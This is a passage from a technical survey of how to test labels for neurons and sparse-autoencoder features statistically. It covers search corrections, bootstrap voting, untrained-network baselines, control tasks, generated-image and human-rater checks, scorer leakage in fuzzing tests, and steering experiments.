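This step is sound for a fresh dataset. If every score is within $\Delta/2$ of its true value, no rival can overtake $c^*$.

The next step contains errors. If $k$ of the $K$ votes went to labels in $S$, the main text gives this lower limit:

$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{K-k-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

The appendix ends with a similar sum, but with $p$ and $1-p$ swapped. With 100 trials, 95 votes in the set and $p$ = 0.05, the main text's sum is 0.44 and the appendix's is practically zero.

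Neither is the sum that the argument calls for. The right label can be missing from $S$ only if all the votes in $S$ were wrong. Since the procedure always collects at least $t$ votes, at least $t$ trials must have failed. If the trials were independent, this would give

$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

which is practically 1 in the same example, because 95 failures out of 100 are almost impossible when each has a 5% chance. The published sums are therefore too low in this case, not too high.

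The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. The proof treats the 100 resamples as 100 fresh datasets, but they all come from one. If the original images happen to favour the wrong label, most of the resamples may favour it too. When the chance of that is 5%, adding more votes cannot reduce it to almost nothing. The proof therefore does not establish the theorem's stated coverage for bootstrap resamples.

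Under the same assumptions, the voting is unnecessary, because the bound for all concepts already implies that the label that wins on the original dataset is the right one with probability at least $1-p$. For $p$ = 0.05 and 1,473 concepts, however, the right label would have to lead by about 0.21 in AUC if each concept covers 500 images, and by 0.66 if each covers 50. The AUCs of labels such as "trailer truck" and "garbage truck" are often much closer than that.

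Zrnic and Fithian's method gives a valid candidate set without assuming any margin. It keeps every label whose score is within twice a radius $r$ of the top score, and with the chosen probability this set contains the best label on the list. The radius depends on how many labels are competitive. Suppose there are 1,000 concepts with 500 images each, so that each AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.013. If one label scores 0.90, another 0.85 and the rest about 0.5, only two labels are competitive. The radius is then about 0.03, so the set contains both. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,000 labels would need a radius of about 0.05. Subtracting the 0.03 radius from the top score gives a lower limit of about 0.87 for the winner's true AUC, which corrects for the winner's curse.

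Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, split the data instead. For each candidate, they use one half to find its strongest rival and the other half to test the two against each other. The candidate stays in the set unless the test shows that the rival is better. The method is valid in large samples even when candidates are tied or strongly correlated, as overlapping concepts are. They designed the test for averages over examples, such as accuracy, so it would need some adaptation for AUC.

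### Stable labels can have unstable scores, or be wrong

A feature's explanation can stay much the same on new data while its score changes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) studied about 250 sparse autoencoder features in each of two language models. One model explained each feature, and another scored how well the explanation predicted the feature's activations. When this was repeated with new random examples from the same collection of texts, the explanations remained similar in meaning and the average scores hardly changed. But a feature's score on one draw was a poor guide to its score on the next. Lasting differences between features accounted for at most 35% of the variation in scores, and for practically none under two of the four scoring methods. For three of the four methods, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten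 on another about as much as chance would predict. These scores depend on a language model's judgement, so they may be noisier than an AUC based on human annotations. Still, anyone who selects features by score should first repeat the scoring on new examples.

A label can also be wrong even if it wins every vote. Resampling can't add a missing concept, and concepts with identical columns, such as "pet" and "indoor scene" in the earlier example, would tie in every resample. Software that breaks ties by list order would give every vote to the concept listed first. Resampling also doesn't correct a flaw in the score, such as AUC's bias toward narrow labels, and using more images makes the same mistake more consistent.

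The choice of dataset has a similar effect. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied Network Dissection to one scene classifier twice, first with images from ADE20K and then with images from Pascal, another annotated dataset. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K (IoU 0.069) and "horse" with Pascal (IoU 0.171). The label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, which suggests that most of these neurons don't simply respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the different mix of images is responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. Some of the 60 changes may also be due to sampling variation. Relabelling the neurons on resamples of each dataset would help to measure it.

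## Comparing labels with those of untrained networks and random directions

Even when a label passes a correction for the search, holds up on new images and is chosen every time the images are resampled, an untrained network might have a neuron with an equally good label. An untrained network's weights are random, but its neurons still respond more to some colours, brightness levels and patterns than to others. These features are associated with many concepts. Sky tends to be blue, for example, and snow tends to be bright.

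Suppose an untrained neuron's activation correlates at 0.3 with an image's brightness and is otherwise unrelated to its contents. If 500 of 50,000 images show snow, and they are on average one standard deviation brighter than the rest, the neuron's AUC for "snow" is about 0.58, with a two-sided p-value of about one in ten billion. Held-out images would confirm the result, because the neuron does respond more to snow. It is correct to reject the hypothesis that activation and concept are unrelated, but this is not evidence that the network has learned anything about snow.

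Word identity has the same effect in language models. A language model first converts each token into a vector called its embedding. In an untrained model the embeddings are random, but every occurrence of "awful" gets the same one, so later layers can still carry information about which words a text contains. Any concept associated with particular words, such as whether a film review is negative, is therefore also associated with the activations.

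*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it did not correct for multiple tests.

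The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. Some directions in its layers correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive or negative, across 300 sentences. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for the number of tests, and expect it would remove these weak correlations. They consider a match harder to deal with when it is far above chance but no better than a random network's. Correcting for the number of tests can't detect this problem, so a different comparison is needed.

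### Choosing a baseline

A *baseline* here is an altered version of the network or the data that lacks whatever the researcher thinks accounts for the label. Each baseline tests a different explanation.

| Baseline | What it leaves intact | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled concept labels | The network and its activations | Could the search have found this match in unrelated data? |
| Control task, with random labels for whole words or classes | The network, and the consistency of labels within each word or class | Does the match go beyond recognising individual words or classes? |
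| Random rotation of a layer | All the information in the layer | Do individual neurons match concepts better than random directions do? |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Did the match require training? |
| Random layers on top of trained embeddings | The embeddings | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Partly trained checkpoints | The network's earlier states | When in training did the match appear? |

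The permutation test described earlier, which shuffles the labels, rules out only chance matches. The untrained neuron in the snow example would pass it.

### Running the whole pipeline on the baseline

The comparison is fair only if the baseline gets the same chances to find a good label:

1. Fix the images, the list of concepts, the pooling, the score and the search settings.
2. Label every neuron in the layer, and record each label's score on held-out images.
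3. Build a baseline, for example by giving the network new random weights. Record its activations on the same images and repeat the whole search. If the real pipeline trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), train a new one on the baseline too.
4. Repeat step 3 with different random weights.
5. Compare the distributions of best scores.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the last step into a formal test. The researcher summarises each network with one number, such as its average best AUC or the number of neurons above a cut-off, and computes a p-value with the permutation-test formula given earlier, using baseline networks in place of shuffles. The test is valid with any number of baselines, but the smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 and 0.0099 with 100. Each network counts once, however many neurons it has, because neurons in the same random network share inputs and earlier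 layers and so are not independent.

To judge a single label, a researcher has to compare it with a whole untrained layer, because neuron 154 of an untrained network does not correspond to neuron 154 of the trained one. For the label "Chinese text", one could run several untrained copies of ResNet18 on the same watermarked images and record the highest AUC that any neuron in each copy reaches for that concept. Overlaid text adds sharp edges, so some untrained neurons may separate watermarked photographs from plain ones fairly well, but they should be much worse at separating Chinese script from Latin.

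### Rotating a layer

Network Dissection used a rotation test in 2017 to check whether concepts match individual neurons better than arbitrary directions in the same layer. Bau and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes. They multiplied the activations of the layer's 256 units by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ to get 256 new directions, each a weighted sum of the old units. This rotation loses no information, because multiplying by $Q^T$ restores the original activations. If the next layer undid the rotation, the network would classify every image exactly as before.

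They labelled the rotated units in the usual way and counted how many different concepts matched at least one unit with an IoU above 0.04. The count was 80% lower than for the original units, and it fell progressively as they increased the rotation.

This is good evidence that the neurons of that layer match concepts better than random directions do, but it doesn't prove that training is the reason. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which could set neurons apart from other directions even in an untrained network. Bau and colleagues therefore also labelled an AlexNet with random weights, as well as the scene classifier at different stages of training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 steps, which suggests that these detectors depend on training.

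A layer can also contain concepts that no single neuron matches. Adding batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, seemed to reduce the number of detectors considerably, although the network's accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% compared with 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes freely during training. If so, the concepts may still be present but spread across several neurons.

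### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a baseline for *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from all the activations in a layer. A probe that identifies verbs might rely on grammatical information in the layer, or might memorise that "walk" is usually a verb.

Hewitt and Liang measure the second possibility by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Walk", for example, might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They subtract the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one and call the difference *selectivity*, which is unrelated to the two measures of the same name described earlier. For one layer of ELMo, an early language model, accuracy on parts of speech was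 close to that of a random baseline, but selectivity was much higher. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) used the same method to put the accuracy of part-of-speech probes in context.

Two papers object to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that the random task is relatively trivial and unlike natural language, because a lookup table gives the right answer for every word in the training data, whereas real words can be ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that the control task measures only the probe. When the researchers replaced a trained language model with a random one, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially. The score therefore also depends on how well the network distinguishes between words, and a network that does this well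 could have lower selectivity as a result.

The idea also applies to neuron labels that use INVERT's broad WordNet categories. A researcher could shuffle the 1,000 ImageNet classes among the positions at the bottom of the hierarchy and rerun the search. The new categories would have the same sizes and overlaps as the real ones, but "dog" might now contain teapots and volcanoes. If the shuffled categories score as well as the real ones, the neuron probably responds to a few separate classes rather than to the category. Labels for single classes would score the same as before, so this baseline tests only the category labels.

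### Three tests against random language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied its formal test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each.

Probes used BERT's average activations on 1,000 sentences to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing. But their results at each layer were not statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in networks with random weights, although the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

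In the second, probes predicted parts of speech from BERT's activations for each token, using 500 sentences. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. If the probes had been compared with guessing instead, every layer would have appeared to have learned grammar, even though much of the information was already available from the identity of the words.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the last layers they did clearly better than the random ones. The 45% probably reflects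 learning too, since the embeddings were trained, but it isn't due to the layers above them.

These results may not fully apply to neuron labels, because a probe can combine hundreds of activations to work out which words are present, whereas a neuron label relies on a single activation. A single random neuron may therefore do much worse than a probe on a random layer. The failure to reach significance in the first task also doesn't prove that BERT's layers had learned nothing about sentiment.

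### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAE features are closer to the neurons discussed so far, because each one gives a single number per token and gets its own label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. One version used Pythia's weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained embeddings. As a control, the researchers also ran the trained models with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that a token no longer had a consistent vector.

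A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features from each SAE, based on texts that activated the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether other texts had the right tokens highlighted. The researchers scored these judgements with AUC. In the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores, while the control was close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

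Word identity probably explains much of the random networks' success, since removing it brought the score down to chance. A second measurement supports this, since most features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens. A feature that is active only on "Paris" is easy to explain, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing about Paris.

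The problem affects some networks more than others. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because many of its concepts, like individual words, occur rarely. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be so rare.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, got a more favourable result by adding tests with named concepts. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on one layer of Pythia-1B, before and after the model itself was trained. Automatic explanations scored only slightly higher for the trained model, but its features were much better at predicting properties such as a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news story. They were also better for removing an unwanted cue, such as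 gender, from a classifier of professions.

Probes on the whole layer were right 94% of the time for the trained network and 84% for the random one, so a probe can score well even on a random network. The random network did better on another measure, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that these scores may not be comparable because they are relative to each network's own starting accuracy. They also scored explanations differently from Heap and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

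### Random features in a trained network

An SAE feature could also get a good label because of the trained network, even if the SAE learned nothing useful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They left the language model unchanged and restricted what the SAE could learn. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction for rebuilding the layer's activations. One baseline fixed the encoder's weights at random values, and another fixed the decoder's. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

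The main tests used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 features. The headline results show little difference between the baselines and ordinary SAEs:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions from automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
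| Share of variance in the activations that the SAE explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The features in the soft-frozen baseline are not fully random, because training can still move each one a good part of the way towards a concept. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every useful direction is almost at right angles to a random starting point.

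The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on editing facts. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had explanations more than 70% accurate. The exception was predicting a concept from one feature, where guessing would give 0.50. The frozen decoder matched an ordinary SAE at 0.70 in one setting, and the frozen encoder reached 0.65.

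Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, since among tens of thousands of random ones, some will match any given concept by chance. The SAE contains the matching direction by chance, but the match can be real and hold up on new texts because the underlying network is trained. This baseline is therefore still needed when labels are tested on held-out texts.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves, and the large gaps for the fully frozen versions support that reading.

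These baselines are slow to compute because each needs its own SAE. Training one took about 12 hours on a single graphics card, so training 20 would take about 240 hours. Rotations and shuffled labels for ordinary neurons need at most one extra pass through the data.

### Proteins: the answer depends on the concepts

Protein models make it easier to separate what a network has learned from what is already in its input. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model processes it much as a language model processes a sentence, with the 20 standard amino acids in place of words. Biologists have annotated many proteins with properties that depend on context, such as the sites where other molecules bind.

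In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on each layer of ESM-2, a small protein model, and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on another. As a baseline, they shuffled the values within each weight matrix of the model, then trained new SAEs and repeated the analysis.

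| Representation | Most features matching a Swiss-Prot concept in one layer |
|---|---|
| SAE features, trained model | 2,548 |
| Neurons, trained model | 46 |
| SAE features, shuffled weights | 0 |

The shuffled model nevertheless had hundreds of features that strongly matched a single amino acid. A researcher using a list of amino acids would have concluded that SAEs find plenty of concepts in a random network, but testing the same features against the Swiss-Prot list led to the opposite conclusion. The random network preserves the identity of each amino acid, but recognising a binding site requires combining information about many of them, which these random weights didn't do. Simon and Zou tried fewer training settings for the baseline, but that is unlikely to explain a difference between zero and thousands.

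Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, built a baseline into their labelling rule. They trained RumiFold, a language model, to predict the shapes of proteins and answer questions about what proteins do. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the information the model stores about a protein and uses to answer questions. The candidate labels were 562 concepts for individual amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins.

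A feature received a label only if it predicted the concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size did. By this rule, 13.7% of the features got a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained SAE. If features in the trained SAE pass by chance at the same rate, about 8% of its labels are due to chance. The other 86% of features may still be meaningful. They may respond to something that isn't on the list, and the researchers treated missing annotations as negatives, which lowers the scores.

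The baseline is an untrained SAE rather than an untrained network, so comparing against it doesn't show that RumiFold learned these concepts. A more informative comparison is with RumiFold's protein input, which comes from a separate trained model, ESM-C. An SAE on that input had labels for 21.3% of its features, a larger share than for RumiFold, and most of those features detect families of proteins. But of 69 concepts describing active sites, where an enzyme carries out its reaction, the input had dedicated features for 7 and RumiFold for 19. RumiFold's training therefore seems to have added features for active sites, while many of its labels for protein families may reflect information already in its input.

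### When a random network's label is true

Heap and colleagues raise an objection to this kind of comparison. A random network may preserve or even amplify structure already in its input, and an SAE that finds this structure has described the network correctly. They use toy models to argue that both effects are plausible, but leave open which one explains their results.

The objection is right about the labels. The untrained neuron in the earlier example does respond more to snow, and the feature that is active only on "Paris" does detect that word. A good score in a random network therefore doesn't mean that the label is false or that the labelling method has failed.

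Whether a baseline is needed depends on the claim. A neuron used only to sort photographs by whether they show snow just has to work on new photographs. But to claim that a scene classifier has learned to recognise snow, a researcher has to show that its neurons do this better than those of an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends measuring the trained network's gain over the untrained one instead of its gain over guessing.

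A higher score than in the untrained network shows that training mattered, but not that the label is right, because the network might have learned to recognise something else, such as skis. An equal score is also inconclusive. A neuron might respond to blue before training and respond the same way afterwards, while later layers learn to use its response as evidence for sky. Its AUC for "sky" would not change. To detect what the later layers had learned, researchers would have to alter the neuron's activation and see whether the network's output changes.

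## Checking whether a significant label is the right one

A label can pass all the tests described so far and still describe the neuron badly. It may be too narrow, too broad, or a stand-in for a concept missing from the list, as "African chameleon" was for the watermark neuron. Testing on more annotated images of the same kind rarely reveals these errors. Researchers need other evidence, such as neurons whose concept they already know, new pictures, human judgement, or the effect of changing the neuron.

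### Neurons with a known concept

Each output neuron of a classifier has a defined class, so researchers can check whether its label is correct. In the comparison by Bykov and colleagues described earlier, INVERT named the correct class for 73.2% of ResNet18's output neurons and 86.9% of DenseNet161's. Network Dissection did much worse because it had only rough masks.

INVERT failed to pick the correct class for more than a quarter of ResNet18's neurons, even though that class was always on the list. Some of these errors were probably near misses. A neuron trained to detect Siberian huskies also responds strongly to malamutes, and with only about 20 images per class, a few unusual photographs can make the wrong breed rank first. The accuracy figure counts "malamute" as an error, the same as an unrelated label such as "teapot".

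A method that fails on output neurons is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. Success on output neurons is weaker evidence that the method works on hidden neurons, because the best description of a hidden neuron may need several concepts or be missing from the concept list. Output neurons are also a poor test of a search over formulas, because the right answer is always a single concept.

### Generating pictures of the label

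Hidden neurons have no official answer, but if a label is right, new pictures that fit it should activate the neuron. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test this with a text-to-image model, which draws pictures from a written description:

1. Give the label to the model and generate a set of pictures, such as 50.
2. Record the neuron's activations on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
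3. Compare the two sets by AUC, and by the difference between their average activations, measured in standard deviations of the control activations.

They first tried the method on 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet networks. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily.

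Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on six networks, using 50 random neurons from a late hidden layer of each. The methods were INVERT, limited to single concepts; CLIP-Dissect; and MILAN, a small network trained to describe the images that most activate a neuron. The table gives the average AUCs.

| Network | Training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
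| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN clearly came last, partly because it produced descriptions such as "white areas" and "nothing", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. The results don't settle whether INVERT or CLIP-Dissect is better. In the four convolutional networks, the gaps between them are no larger than a different sample of 50 neurons could produce. The gaps are clear only in the two vision transformers, and each method led in one of those. INVERT may also have an advantage when labels are scored by AUC, because it chooses its labels by AUC, as Kopf and colleagues acknowledge. CLIP-Dissect was ahead in five of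 the six networks when labels were scored by the difference in average activation.

In ResNet18, scores were generally lower in the earlier layers, where neurons tend to respond to simpler patterns that are hard to put into words. A low score there could come from a bad label, a bad drawing or both.

The main weakness of testing with generated pictures is that it can't reveal when a label is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds about equally to all dogs, and someone labels it "beagle". Generated beagles outrank all the control photographs without dogs and about half of those with dogs. Dogs make up 11.8% of the ImageNet validation set, so the AUC is about 0.94. Generated pictures of assorted breeds would also score about 0.94, so the test can't distinguish "beagle" from the correct label, "dog".

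Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to how the test sorts its images into positives and negatives. Only the generated pictures count as examples of the concept, and every control photograph counts as a negative, even if it shows the concept. The test therefore needs a score that changes little when images of the concept are counted as negatives, but such a score also changes little when a label is too narrow. They suggest using generated pictures only to measure how reliably the concept activates the neuron, and using human raters or a second model to check whether the real images that activate it show the concept. In the example, fewer than 1% of the real photographs that activate the neuron show beagles, so this second check would show that the label is too narrow.

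### Asking people about more than the top images

Human raters can check whether a label fits real images, including ones that activate the neuron only weakly. The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues, described earlier, used raters to estimate how well a label correlates with a neuron's activation across the whole ImageNet validation set.

A random sample of images would be inefficient, because most concepts are rare and few of the sampled images would show them. The researchers chose images with a probability roughly proportional to

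$$|\tilde a_i \, \tilde c_i|$$

where $\tilde a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\tilde c_i$ is an image-text model's estimate that the concept is present, both measured as distances from their averages. The images that affect the correlation most are therefore the most likely to reach a rater. The calculation then gives less weight to images that had a higher chance of selection, which removes the bias.

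This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 30. Two raters judged 90 images for each label, and testing all 1,000 labels cost $720.

Linear Explanations, which fits concepts to a neuron's full range of activations, had the highest average correlation of the five methods in the study, at 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. INVERT averaged about 0.12, as did two methods based on language models: Describe-and-Dissect, which describes the images that activate the neuron most, and MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on the neuron. The researchers suggest that the language-model methods did no better than simpler ones because they focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of those descriptions varies from neuron to neuron.

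INVERT's results look very different in the two studies. In the last hidden layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, its labels had an average AUC of 0.96 on generated pictures. In the same layer of the same kind of network, the raters' answers gave an average correlation of 0.13 to 0.16, depending on how the researchers combined them. Each study drew its own sample of neurons, and rating errors lower the correlation somewhat. But both results can be right, because pictures of the labelled concept may activate a neuron reliably and still make up only a small part of what activates it.

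Longer explanations can recover some of what a single concept misses. Before recruiting raters, the researchers scored more methods using the image-text model's concept labels. Replacing single concepts with longer formulas raised INVERT's average correlation from 0.19 to 0.23 in ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.13 to 0.11 in the vision transformer. The version of Linear Explanations that uses ImageNet's class labels can give either a single concept or a weighted sum, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Using weighted sums raised its correlation from 0.18 to 0.29 in ResNet-50 and from 0.27 to 0.32 in the transformer.

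The study covers only late layers of two ImageNet networks. Its raters were not experts, so errors are especially likely for labels that need specialist knowledge, such as dog breeds.

### Test items that reveal the answer

For features of language models, another language model usually replaces human raters. In a common test called *fuzzing*, this scorer takes an explanation and a text with some tokens marked, then classifies the marked tokens as fitting the explanation or not. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured how well a simple rule could do without using the explanation.

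The data came from Neuronpedia, a public website with explanations of sparse autoencoder features. When a text activates the feature, the site's software marks every token with at least 30% of that text's highest activation, which is 1.9 tokens on average. When a text doesn't activate the feature, it marks a fixed number of tokens, 3.6 on average. A rule that used this fixed number and only counted marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 1,001 test runs for 500 GPT-2 features. Language models given the explanations averaged 0.838. A second rule, which used only the unlabelled marks in each run and not the fixed number, still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

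A token's position alone can also predict its activation. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so 91% of the activating excerpts peak on the ninth token. Predicting activity only on that token gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations.

The language models don't seem to have relied on counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the test so that the marks no longer indicated the answer, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of one of the original scorers changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no evidence that position cues changed the ranking of features, but the test for this was weak, because it failed to detect a cue that Chen had planted in each of 200 trials.

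Chen therefore proposes treating a score as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and falls to that rule's level or below when the explanation comes from another feature. On texts cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when given the right explanation and 0.01 when given a shuffled one. Simple rules based on position scored close to zero.

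The same control is useful for generated pictures. A neuron that responds to the smooth look of generated pictures, whatever they show, would score well with any label. Testing it on pictures generated from other neurons' labels would reveal this. Kopf and colleagues made a similar comparison with random labels, but only for output neurons.

### Building a detector from labelled neurons

If the labels are right, the neurons should work as detectors on new data. Bykov and colleagues tried this with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each ImageNet concept, they found the neuron with the highest AUC among the 1,024 in a late layer. They then combined some of these neurons by hand to detect kinds of scene that ImageNet doesn't label.

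For "boathouse", they reasoned that a picture would probably show a boat, a house and water, and chose the neurons for "boat", "house" and "lakeside". After rescaling each activation to between 0 and 1, they combined them with a form of AND for graded values, the minimum:

$$g(x) = \min\big(f_{\text{boat}}(x),\; f_{\text{house}}(x),\; f_{\text{lakeside}}(x)\big)$$

The result is high only when all three activations are high. On Places365 scene photographs, this combination detected boathouses better than any of the three neurons alone. The researchers built six such combinations and report similar gains.

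In a second experiment, they took 46 classes from another image collection, Caltech101, that had a close match in ImageNet. They used one neuron per class as a classifier, without further training. Accuracy was 40 to 63% in four networks, while guessing would give about 2%. With ten neurons per class joined by AND, accuracy was 69 to 86% in three of the networks but 31% in AlexNet. Training a new final layer in the usual way gave 92 to 98%.

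These results show that the associations hold on new collections of photographs, but that could happen even if the labels weren't exactly right. For example, if the "boat" neuron responded to water instead, it would still help find boathouses. Testing it on pictures of boats on dry land and of lakes without boats would show whether it responds to boats or water. The researchers also started from a concept and picked the best of 1,024 neurons, so the results don't show how well a typical neuron's label fits. Comparing the boathouse detector with many random sets of three neurons would show how much of its success depends on the labels.

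### Changing the feature and watching the output

None of these checks shows what a neuron or feature does to the model's output. Researchers can test this by *steering* the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to a layer's activations while the model writes and seeing how the text changes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) used steering to test labels based on the texts that activate a feature most.

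One study gave small language models 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as a request for a recipe. It then looked for features that were more active on the introspective answers. To test this search on Qwen3-1.7B, the study shuffled the answers between the two groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference among about 32,000 features each time. These largest differences averaged 1.43, and none reached the 31.55 found with the original groups, so the p-value was below 0.005. The study's 12 main features also stayed among the top 50 in all 500 bootstrap resamples.

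This is a maximum-statistic permutation test, so it accounts for choosing among thousands of features. But it only shows that at least one feature separates the two kinds of answer. It doesn't test the feature's label or the effect of steering. The shuffles also treated answers as independent, although each prompt produced 100 of them, so shuffling whole prompts would be stricter.

One feature in Gemma-2-2B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements that the model has no feelings because it is an AI. Without steering, 97% of 36 introspective answers contained such a disclaimer. When the researchers pushed the feature in the negative direction, by about a quarter of the typical size of the layer's activations, this fell to 61%. The label would lead us to expect that drop, but not that the share of answers using a collective "we" would rise from 6% to 100%. The text remained about as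 varied as normal.

Amplifying a Qwen feature with the same label had an even less expected effect, reducing disclaimers from 88% to 34% and replacing many of them with musings about contemplation. However, 84 of the 96 answers were heavily repetitive, so the Gemma result is stronger evidence. In both models, the label described when the feature was active but not all the effects of changing its activation.

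Strong steering in any direction can damage text, so these experiments need a control. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features together, 7 of 72 answers filled up with meaningless codes. Random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount did this in 6 of 2,400 answers, so this kind of damage depended on the direction of the distortion and not just on its size. The usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for immediate repetition and very short answers, flagged nothing in some conditions where the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal.

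It is unclear how often labels are incomplete in this way, because the evidence comes mainly from two features and a planned check of 50 Qwen features found no further clear cases. Steering can push a model into states that it never reaches by itself, so the collective "we" may not be part of what the Gemma feature normally does. Small changes on ordinary inputs are easier to interpret. For example, a researcher could set the watermark neuron's activation on watermarked cartons to its usual value on plain ones and see how far the "carton" score falls.

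### A report for one neuron

The example below and its numbers are invented. In it, a researcher picked one hidden neuron in advance and split the ImageNet validation set into two halves of 25,000 images each. The researcher then used INVERT to choose the label on the first half, with a beam size of 3, a formula length of 2 and a minimum concept fraction of 0.5%.

| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
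| Label | truck AND NOT pickup |
| Score on the first half | AUC 0.93 |
| Concept fraction | 0.6% (six classes, 150 images in each half) |
| Formulas searched | 20,622 scored, out of about 17 million possible |
| p-value corrected for the search | 0.001 (none of 999 shuffled searches did as well) |
| Held-out score | AUC 0.92 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.95) |
| Held-out precision and recall | 0.36 and 0.60, counting the top 250 images as active |
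| Random-network score | AUC 0.71 for the same label, the best of any neuron in 20 untrained copies |
| Bootstrap share | 91 of 100 resamples |
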